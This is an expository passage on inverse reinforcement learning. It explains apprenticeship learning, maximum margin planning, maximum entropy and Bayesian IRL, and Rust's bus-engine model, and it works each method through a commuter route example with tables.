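Their last algorithm is for an observer who has demonstrations but not the whole policy. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds weights under which the demonstrations have a higher value than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies the demonstrations must outperform, and finds new weights. The loop has no stopping rule, so the user ends it when satisfied with the result.

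### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into a method with a stopping rule and a guarantee. It goes as follows.

1. Estimate the agent's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weight vector w, of length 1 at most, that makes the agent's lead over its closest rival as large as possible. The lead over a policy π is w·(μ_E − μ(π)), and the rivals are all the policies found so far. The smallest lead is the margin, t.
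4. If t is at most ε, a tolerance set in advance, stop.
5. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the rivals, and return to step 3.

Step 3 is the problem a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only μ_E and the other contains the rivals. Because the limit is on the length of w, the problem is a quadratic program, which is slightly harder to solve than a linear program.

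The commute needs only three rounds. Suppose the learner starts with the policy of always taking route A.

| Round | Rivals | Weight on minutes | Weight on turns | Margin | Best route for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.71 | −0.71 | 4.24 | C |
| 2 | A, C | −0.55 | −0.83 | 0.83 | B |
| 3 | A, B, C | any | any | 0 | stop |

In the first round, the learner compares the driver's route, B, only with A. B takes longer than A and has fewer turns, so the weights that give the widest margin reward long journeys. The best route under these weights is C. Adding C to the rivals in the second round corrects the sign of the weight on journey time, and the best route is now B, as observed. In the third round, B is itself a rival, so no weights can score the driver's route above every rival.

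Under the second-round weights, a turn counts as 1.5 minutes of driving. A and C then both come to 16 minutes and B to 14.5, so B leads each by 1.5. (Rescaling the weights to length 1 turns this lead into the margin of 0.83.) The driver's choice of B fits any value in the range, and the margin rule selects 1.5. That figure also depends on the routes the driver never takes. If route C took 20 minutes instead of 16, the same daily choice of B would make a turn count as 2.5 minutes.

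Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point, μ̄, which represents a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights are μ_E − μ̄, the direction from that point to the agent's feature expectations. After finding the best policy for those weights, the learner moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. It stops when the remaining distance is at most ε. In the commute example, this gives the same rounds as the table. In larger problems the two versions can differ, because the original compares the agent with every earlier policy, while the projection version compares it with one mixture.

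When the loop stops, the learner has a collection of policies. For any weights of length 1 or less, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the agent, but which one depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person look at the policies and pick one, or mixing them by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. With the right probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations lie within ε of the agent's. For k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough.

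### How much data and computing does the guarantee require?

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

```
k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) )
```

They also prove how many demonstrations, m, are enough for the final policy to have a value within ε of the agent's, with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)
```

The second bound comes from the error in estimating μ_E. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The error in the average of these totals shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving ε requires four times as many demonstrations. To keep the estimate of μ_E within ε/2 of its true value, Abbeel and Ng require the error in each of the k totals to be below ε/(2√k), and squaring this puts a factor of k into the bound. The logarithm accounts for the chance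 that at least one of the k estimates has an unusually large error.

For example, take 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Rewards are at most 1 in size, so no policy can be worth more than 10, which makes ε = 1 a loose tolerance. The bound still requires about 19,000 demonstrations, and the formula in the proof gives about 11,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment also had 15 features, but it used one demonstration and 30 rounds. The bounds have to hold for every possible MDP, including very unfavourable ones, so they are a poor guide to how much data a particular problem needs. They do show that the number of demonstrations and rounds needed doesn't depend on the number of states.

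The guarantee covers the policy's performance, not the weights. For example, the driver who tosses a coin between A and C has feature expectations of (13, 2). Starting again from A, the learner first finds weights of 0.83 on minutes and −0.55 on turns, for which the best route is C. An equal mixture of A and C matches the driver exactly, so the loop stops. The learner has reproduced the driver's behaviour perfectly, but the only weights it used give a higher reward to longer journeys.

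The same example shows that the guarantee holds even if the agent isn't optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, "without necessarily succeeding". However, the learner also copies the agent's failures, such as tossing a coin when B would be better.

### Experiments on a grid and a simulated motorway

On the 128 by 128 grid, each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Each of the 64 regions had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, so most weights were zero. The agent followed the optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simpler ones. One repeated the agent's action in any cell where the agent had been observed and otherwise moved at random. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region. One of them always made the agent's most frequent move there, and the other chose moves at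 random with the same frequencies as the agent.

Abbeel and Ng's method approached the agent's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. Telling the learner which regions had a reward reduced the number further. The region rules never reached the agent's performance, however many demonstrations they had, because the best move can differ between cells in the same region. This is good evidence that learning a short list of weights can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the true reward in this test was exactly a weighted sum of the learner's features, as the method assumes.

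The driving simulator was a less controlled test with human demonstrations. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or onto the grass on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road. Ten more recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, and a distance of zero meant a collision. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

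- "nice" avoided collisions above all, and then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the grass;
- "nasty" hit as many cars as possible;
- "right lane nice" kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars;
- "right lane nasty" drove on the grass and came back to hit cars in the right lane;
- "middle lane" stayed in the middle and ignored all other cars.

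The learner ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. The collision columns below give the share of time in collision.

| Style | Collisions, person | Collisions, learner | Weight on collision | Weight on left lane | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |
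| Nasty | 11.67% | 13.32% | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | −0.1056 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.00% | 5.69% | 0.1079 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 |
| Middle lane | 6.00% | 5.42% | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 |

The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in all five styles. Although the guarantee doesn't cover the weights, Abbeel and Ng write that the values "generally make intuitive sense". The weights on collisions support this. They are negative for the two nice styles, positive for the two nasty ones, and close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars.

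An observer could read the large differences between weights in this table as preferences, but not the small ones. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane, so nothing in the recording shows which of them this driver disliked more. Yet the right lane's weight is almost twice as negative as the left lane's. The "nice" driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but those two weights are practically equal.

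### Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng's rule requires the same margin over every rival policy, whether it differs from the demonstration at one junction or at every step. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) require a wider margin over policies that are more wrong, as measured by a loss. The loss could be, for example, the number of places a path visits that the demonstrated path does not. A path with two such places must then score at least 2 points lower than the demonstration, and a path with fifty must score at least 50 points lower.

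They also learn from several maps at once. Each map comes with its own features and its own demonstration, and the learner looks for one set of weights that works on all of them. In its simplest form, the fit minimises

```
λ/2 · ‖w‖²  +  average over maps of  { max over paths y of [ w·f(y) + L(y) ]  −  w·f(demonstration) }
```

Here f(y) is the list of feature totals along path y, and L(y) is its loss. The part in curly brackets is zero if the demonstration beats every other path by the required margin, and positive otherwise. The method can therefore tolerate a few demonstrations that no weights explain, though each one adds to the quantity being minimized. The squared length of w keeps the weights small, and λ sets the balance between small weights and a close fit to the demonstrations. Zero weights no longer explain the demonstration perfectly, because they give it no margin over any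 other path.

Ratliff and colleagues first write the problem as one large quadratic program, but that becomes too big for real maps. Their alternative repeats four operations:

1. Add a bonus to the reward at every place off the demonstrated path, which makes wrong paths more attractive than they should be.
2. Use a fast route planner to find the best path under this altered reward.
3. Lower the weights on features that the planner's path has more of than the demonstration, and raise the weights on features that it has less of.
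4. Shrink all the weights slightly towards zero.

If the planner finds the demonstrated path despite the bonus, the demonstration has the required margin. Planning a route is the only computationally demanding operation, so the learner can use any fast existing planner for the problem. A*, the planner used in the experiments, requires each step to have a positive cost. If all features are positive or zero, the learner can ensure this by resetting any weight with the wrong sign after each update.

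In the commute example, if A and C count as equally wrong, maximum margin planning with no tolerance for violations again gives a turn the same weight as 1.5 minutes of driving. If A counts as twice as wrong as C, perhaps because it shares less road with B, a turn weighs as much as 1.8 minutes. Both weights explain the driver's choice, and they differ only because the observer scored the mistakes differently.

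Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on path planning for outdoor robots. In the first experiment, the features came from the colours in a satellite image. After training on a single path that followed a road, the learner planned paths along roads in another part of the image. It planned paths under tree cover when the training path stayed among the trees instead.

In the second experiment, the features came from a helicopter's laser scan and included elevation, reflectance and local shape. The learned paths mostly kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass, even where they differed from the demonstrated route. For comparison, the team trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. If mistakes were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get ten moves in a row right only about one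 time in five. A second comparison used costs learned from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost. This also did worse on new terrain, even though the labeller had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The comparison somewhat favours maximum margin planning, because error was measured by the loss that the method was designed to reduce.

Unlike Abbeel and Ng, Ratliff and colleagues take no position on whether the agent has a reward. They use weights because planning with them produces good paths on new maps. The method therefore depends less on the agent being optimal, but it also gives less reason to read the weights as what the agent wants.

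### Outperforming the agent when the signs are known

A learner that matches the agent's feature expectations performs about as well as the agent, even when the agent performs poorly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) show that the learner can outperform the agent if the sign of every weight is known. They define each feature so that more of it is never worse, and allow only nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

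They then treat the problem as a game between two players. The learner picks a policy, or a mixture of policies. An opponent picks the weights that make this policy look as poor as possible compared with the agent's. The learner wants the mixture ψ with the best worst case:

```
v* = max over ψ of  min over w of  [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]
```

The result, v*, is never negative. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player chooses first, so we can assume the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then respond with an optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the agent's. When v* is above zero, the learner does better than the agent whatever the true weights are, as long as their signs are right.

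The coin-tossing driver is such a case, with fewer minutes and fewer turns as the two good things. Compared with the coin toss, taking B every day saves a turn but no minutes, so an opponent who puts all the weight on minutes can hold the gain to zero. Taking B on five days out of six and A on the sixth averages 12.5 minutes and 1.5 turns. This saves half a minute and half a turn over the coin toss, so the gain is 0.5 whatever weights the opponent picks, and no other mixture guarantees more. For the driver who always takes B, no mixture of routes improves on both counts, so v* is zero and the learner takes B too.

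To solve larger games, Syed and Schapire keep one number per feature, all equal at first. In each round, the learner scales the numbers to add up to 1, finds the best policy for those weights, and compares its feature expectations with the agent's. It then multiplies each number by a factor that shrinks the better the policy did on that feature, so weight moves towards the features on which the learner lags behind. At the end, the learner mixes the policies from all rounds in equal shares. The imaginary opponent chooses the weights in this procedure, so they are not an estimate of the agent's preferences.

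In Syed and Schapire's bound, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's it grows slightly faster than the number of features itself. This makes little difference when there are few features. For the earlier example with 15 features, both bounds are about 11,000 rounds. With 1,000 features, Syed and Schapire's is about 28,000, while Abbeel and Ng's is more than a million.

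Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and didn't care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's projection method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
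| Syed and Schapire's method | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's projection method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad demonstrator was trying to hit cars, but the new method learned to avoid them because its feature definitions ruled out a preference for collisions in advance. The outcome in the table is the same as with no demonstrations at all. This is a clear improvement for someone who wants a good driver, but it can mislead an observer who wants to know what the agent is pursuing. Abbeel and Ng's method correctly gave the "nasty" driver a positive weight on collisions.

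Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the feature's sign is uncertain. If the expert does this for every feature, v* is always zero and the method goes back to imitating the agent.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still part of the standard introduction to IRL. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, presents Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning as two of three popular IRL methods. The third, maximum entropy IRL, does not assume that the agent always picks the best option.

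Theoretical work still uses Abbeel and Ng's set-up. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) keeps the linear reward and the goal of performing nearly as well as the agent on a reward the learner never sees. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) describes linear rewards as common in the imitation learning literature, and considers a learner that must match the whole distribution of the agent's total reward instead of only its average. Such a learner would distinguish a driver whose journey always takes 13 minutes from one whose journey takes 10 or 16 minutes with equal probability.

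*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the effort needed to collect demonstrations by letting the learner choose each one's starting state. The aim is again a policy whose shortfall is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner looks for states where its current policy may be losing value and asks for demonstrations that would show how much. The paper gives a separate rule for learning the reward itself, because the most informative demonstrations for that may not be the most informative for finding a good policy.

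Recent applications to human behaviour often drop the assumption of optimality. In Morales and Ferreri's work on side-by-side vehicles, for instance, the weights are fitted to make the drivers' choices probable. Strict optimality doesn't allow for ordinary variation in behaviour. If the driver took each of the three routes on at least one morning, all three would have to be equally good, which is true only if every weight is zero.

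## How are the weights fitted when the agent makes mistakes?

Suppose the driver takes route B on 70% of mornings, A on 20% and C on 10%. No useful weights make all three routes optimal. Even if the driver never took C, a single morning on A would mean that a turn had to count as exactly 1 minute, however often the driver took B.

Maximum margin planning can tolerate such mornings with a penalty. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it has serious drawbacks when no reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often because people are imperfect and models leave out things that people respond to. The method also does not assign probabilities to paths, so an observer cannot use it to judge how surprising a morning on A would be.

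The methods below assume a noisily rational agent instead, so mistakes are random, and the more expensive they are, the rarer. (An agent that errs in the same direction every time needs a different model.)

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues look for a probability distribution over whole paths whose average features equal the observed averages. Usually many distributions do. In the commute, the observed averages are 12.7 minutes and 1.5 turns, and with only three routes, just one set of shares produces them. But suppose there is also a route D, with 13 minutes and 2 turns, exactly halfway between A and C. Replacing one morning on A and one on C with two mornings on D changes neither average, so all of these shares fit:

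| A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 15.4% | 70% | 5.4% | 9.1% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 70% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is the sum of −P log P over all paths, which is zero when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages. Here that is the middle row. The averages give no evidence that the driver avoids D completely, as the first row implies, or avoids C completely, as the third row implies. The middle row adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

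The form of this distribution follows from a short calculation. Let f(i) be the feature totals of path i, and f̃ the observed averages.

```
maximise     −Σ P(i) log P(i)
subject to    Σ P(i) f(i) = f̃   and   Σ P(i) = 1

Setting the derivative for each P(i) to zero gives
              −log P(i) − 1 + w·f(i) + η = 0
so            P(i) = exp(w·f(i)) / Z(w),   where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(j))
```

The numbers w and η are Lagrange multipliers, which enforce the constraints. There is one w for each feature, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that these multipliers can be read as reward weights. Paths with equal reward, w·f(i), are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. So the observer arrives at a model of a noisily rational agent without having assumed one at the start.

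### Fitting the weights

The weights that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the observed paths most probable. The average log-probability of the observed paths is

```
L(w)   =  w·f̃  −  log Z(w)

∇L(w)  =  f̃  −  Σ P(i) f(i)
       =  observed feature averages  −  expected feature averages
```

The second line holds because the derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f(i) under the current weights. To increase the likelihood, the learner raises the weight on features the agent accumulates more of than this average and lowers the weight on those it accumulates less of. When the transitions are deterministic, L has no local peaks below the highest one, so gradient ascent with small enough steps leads to the best weights.

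In the commute example, the learner can start with weights of zero, which make the three routes equally likely. The expected averages are then 13 minutes and 1.67 turns.

| | Weight on minutes | Weight on turns | Expected minutes | Expected turns | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 13.00 | 1.67 | −0.30, −0.17 |
| After one full step | −0.30 | −0.17 | 11.98 | 2.34 | +0.72, −0.84 |
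| Exact fit | −1.18 | −1.60 | 12.70 | 1.50 | 0, 0 |

The driver's journeys take fewer minutes and have fewer turns on average than they would if every route were equally likely, so both weights become negative. Adding the whole gradient changes the weights too much, so real implementations take smaller steps. Here, the full step makes A the most probable route, and the expected journeys become too short and have too many turns. The next correction therefore raises the weight on minutes and lowers the weight on turns.

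At the exact fit, each minute lowers the reward by 1.18 and each turn lowers it by 1.60, so a turn is as bad as about 1.35 minutes. The model reproduces the shares of 20%, 70% and 10% perfectly, but this isn't evidence that it is right, because two weights can reproduce any shares of these three routes as long as the driver takes each one at least occasionally. If the driver only ever took B, the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew, and there would be no best fit without a penalty on large weights.

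The size of the weights reflects how consistent the driver is. Halving both weights still makes a turn equivalent to 1.35 minutes of travel time, but lowers the predicted share of mornings on route B from 70% to 52%. If roadworks add 2 minutes to route B, the model predicts that the driver will take A on 55% of mornings, C on 27% and B on 18%. The optimality assumption did not determine what the driver would do in this case.

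The fitted feature expectations match the observed ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies, and the learner needs only one policy instead of a collection.

### Calculating the expected features without listing every path

The gradient requires the average features of all possible paths, and a real road network has too many paths to list. Thirty junctions in a row, with two ways forward at each, give more than a billion paths. Ziebart and colleagues compute the average without listing the paths, using one pass backward from the goal and one pass forward from the start.

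Suppose a small network has a start, a goal and one junction between them. A direct road from the start to the goal has a reward of −2. Another road leads from the start to the junction, and two roads lead from the junction to the goal. Each of these three roads has a reward of −1, so all three paths from start to goal have a total reward of −2. In the backward pass, the learner computes a number Z for each place, which is the sum of exp(total reward) over all paths from that place to the goal.

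1. At the goal, Z is 1.
2. Each of the two roads from the junction contributes e⁻¹ × 1 = 0.368, so Z at the junction is 0.736.
3. At the start, the direct road contributes e⁻² × 1 = 0.135, and the road to the junction contributes e⁻¹ × 0.736 = 0.271. Z is 0.406.
4. The probability of each road is its share of Z. At the start, the driver heads for the junction with probability 0.271/0.406, or two-thirds. At the junction, each road has probability one-half.

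In the forward pass, the learner places a probability of 1 at the start and divides it among the roads. Two-thirds of it reaches the junction and splits evenly there, so each of the three paths has a probability of one-third. The learner then multiplies each road's features by the probability that the driver uses that road, and adds up the results to get the expected feature counts.

Both passes visit each road once per time step, however many paths run through it. If the network has loops, paths can go on indefinitely, so the learner stops after a large fixed number of steps. The learner has to repeat both passes every time the weights change, which takes about as long as solving the MDP again. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, avoid this by fitting the value of each state and then calculating the reward from the values with an explicit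 formula. On their grid worlds, this gave the same result as maximum entropy IRL about 20 times faster. The drawback is that the reward is generally not a weighted sum of features, even if the values are.

### Choosing one action at a time

Other methods apply the exponential rule to each action instead of to whole paths. In each state, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards.

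This gives different answers on the same small network. At the start, both roads lead to a best total cost of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. One is the direct path. The other splits at a junction into two paths, which have a probability of 25% each, although all three paths are equally good. On the return trip over the same network, all three roads leave from the same place, so each path has a probability of one-third.

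Ziebart and colleagues object that the best path may not be the most probable one. For instance, if the direct road cost 2.2 instead of 2, it would be the worst of the three paths but still the most likely, at 45% compared with 27.5% for each of the others.

Counting whole paths can also mislead. Suppose the two roads from the junction run along opposite sides of a small park. Most drivers would think of them as one route, and an even split between that route and the direct road would be reasonable. The maximum entropy model gives two-thirds of the trips to the route by the park, only because its two sides count as separate paths.

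### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared these assumptions on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They assumed the weights are the same for every destination, which let them learn a single set from all the trips.

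Each path had 22 features, which were the miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight on or made an ordinary or hard turn to the left or right. The team divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end. To save time, the team fitted the maximum entropy model using only a class of reasonably good paths.

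| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest expected time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It matched 3.5 percentage points more of the distance than maximum margin planning. The better action-level version achieved 2.45 of those points, so most of the gain came from allowing for mistakes and the rest from applying the exponential rule to whole paths. The choice between whole paths and individual actions mattered more for probabilities. Average log-probability differed by 1.06, so the maximum entropy model typically gave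 the driver's actual path almost three times the probability that the action-level model did.

Simply predicting the fastest route matched 72% of the distance, partly because sensible routes between the same two points tend to share roads. Even the best model predicted nearly the whole route on only about half of the trips. The test measured prediction, so it doesn't show that the fitted weights are the drivers' true preferences. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers converted them to seconds by setting the weight on interstate driving to match travel at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each additional road segment counts as 1.4 extra seconds of driving, on top of the segment's other features.

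### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights and doesn't show how many others would fit almost as well. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead compute a probability for every possible reward. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before any behaviour is seen, and multiply it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward. They use the action-level rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*). A larger α means the observer is more confident that the agent chooses well.

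In the commute example, suppose each minute reduces the reward by 1, α is 1, and the observer initially considers three possible penalties for a turn equally plausible.

| Price of a turn | Before any data | After one morning on B | After ten mornings (2 on A, 7 on B, 1 on C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 1.5 minutes | 33% | 37% | 74% |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 38% | 7% |

One morning barely changes the observer's opinion. Ten mornings favour 1.5 minutes but don't rule out the other two prices.

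Real problems have too many possible rewards to list like this, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk. At each step, their algorithm proposes a small change to the reward and accepts it with a probability that depends on how plausible the new reward is compared with the current one. Calculating Q* from scratch every time would be slow, so the algorithm keeps the current policy and updates it only when necessary. A small change to the reward usually leaves the optimal policy as it was, and when it doesn't, the new policy is usually close to the old one.

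If the observer needs a single estimate of the reward, the average of the sampled rewards has the smallest expected squared error. It is also the right reward to plan with, because any fixed policy's value is linear in the reward. The policy's average value over all plausible rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward.

The prior can also represent knowledge about the problem. If most states probably have no reward, the observer can use a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under this prior, if the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's method returns. Ng and Russell's penalty on the absolute size of rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that most rewards are close to zero.

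They tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned too few steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and good policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's method, but the comparison favored the Bayesian method because Ng and Russell's assumes an optimal agent. The main practical obstacle is computing time. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

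An observer can also keep the action-level rule and drop the prior. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the one set of feature weights that makes the observed actions most probable. Vroman also extends the method to demonstrations by agents with different goals, sorting the demonstrations into groups and fitting separate weights to each.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

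The maximum entropy formula needs a correction when transitions are random. Ziebart and colleagues originally multiplied exp(w·f) for each path by the probability of the transitions along it, as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Where chance matters more, this approximation makes the agent appear to seek risk.

Suppose a driver chooses between a road that always takes 13 minutes and one that takes 10 or 16 with equal probability. Both roads have the same average time and the same number of turns. At the fitted weight of −1.18 per minute, the formula gives the unpredictable road a probability of about 95%, because exp(w·f) is much larger for the 10-minute outcome than for the others. In effect, the formula assumes that the driver can choose which outcome occurs. This also distorts the fit. If a driver uses the two roads equally often, the only weight on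 time that reproduces this is zero, which would imply that the driver doesn't care about time.

Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to the definition of entropy. The entropy of whole paths is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Brian Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. Among all policies that match the observed feature expectations, the learner picks the one with the most entropy of this kind. That policy satisfies three equations:

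```
Q(s, a)  =  w·φ(s, a)  +  γ E[ V(next state) ]
V(s)     =  log Σ exp Q(s, a)        (sum over the actions a)
π(a|s)   =  exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )
```

These are the standard equations for an optimal policy, except that the logarithm of the sum replaces the largest Q in the definition of V. This logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum and exceeds the largest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Because Q includes the average over possible next states, the two roads in the example now have equal values, and the driver takes each half the time, whatever the penalty per minute.

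As before, the learner solves the equations for the current weights, working backward from the end, then follows the policy forward to get the expected features. It then adjusts the weights by the observed features minus the expected ones. When transitions are deterministic, the causal version is the same as the original.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had already derived these equations in a different way. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine and paid running costs that rose with its mileage, or paid to replace it, which reset the mileage to zero. In a footnote, Rust describes the task as the "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from the decisions.

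If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at one fixed mileage, but the recorded replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust assumed that Zurcher also saw things the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a lack of free service bays. He considered the common remedy, adding random errors to the optimal decisions when fitting the model, inconsistent because it assumes an agent who optimises and then departs from the optimum at random.

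Rust represented the missing information as a random amount added to the value of each option every month. If these amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the probability of each option is proportional to exp Q, where Q is the option's value before the random amount is added. The equations of this "dynamic logit" model match those of maximum causal entropy because, as Kang explains, two different quantities happen to have the same formula, up to a constant. The expected value of the best option, once Gumbel amounts are added, is log Σ exp Q plus a constant, and the highest possible sum of average value and entropy is log Σ exp Q.

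The economic reading also explains why a junction is worth more when it offers a choice of roads. A driver who will see the traffic before choosing between two roads is better off than one who has only a single road, even if both roads are equally good on average.

In Rust's simplest version, the reward has two features, replacement and mileage. His algorithm searches for the best weights in an outer loop and solves the MDP for each candidate in an inner loop, as maximum entropy IRL does. He estimated the weights from 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses. The weights are in units of the random amounts, so he used Zurcher's actual replacement bills to convert them to dollars. The mileage weights below are converted using the same bills.

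| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weight on replacement | 11.73 | 10.08 |
| Cost weight on mileage | 4.83 | 2.29 |
| Average replacement bill | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| Cost weight on mileage if Zurcher ignored the future | 109.90 | 71.51 |

The difference in weights between the two sets of buses fits the records. Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, although they cost about 25% more to replace. This makes sense if their running costs rose faster. But the estimates are imprecise. The weight of 4.83, for example, has a standard error of 1.79.

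The last row shows how much the weights depend on the rest of the model. Replacing an engine saves running costs for years, so a small monthly saving can justify it. A manager who looked only at the current month would need a far stronger dislike of mileage to make the same decisions, so the weight fitted under that assumption is 23 times as large for the newer buses and 31 times as large for the older ones. Rust tested the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future. The test rejected it for the newer buses (p = 0.03) and fell just short of the usual threshold for the older ones (p = 0.05). The rejection was much stronger with all the buses together, but Rust also found that the two sets differ too much to combine safely.

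Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found that the original program made a rounding error when processing the mileage data, which misclassified about 60 of the 8,156 monthly observations. Correcting the error barely changed the cost weights or the test results.

The model also assumes that, once mileage is taken into account, the information missing from the records in one month is unrelated to what is missing in the next. Rust admits this is a strong assumption, and an unrecorded worn part would violate it by affecting many months in a row. Rust also could not determine from the data how costs rise with mileage. His test rejected neither a straight line nor any of the several curves he tried, so he chose the straight line partly on judgement.

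### How quickly does the error shrink?

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves how accurate the fitted weights become as demonstrations accumulate. The paper studies the causal entropy model with linear rewards and a fixed number of time steps. The learner chooses weights that minimise the gap between the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy could achieve under those weights and the total reward that the demonstrations achieved. The paper calls this the min-max method because the learner minimises a quantity that contains a maximum over policies.

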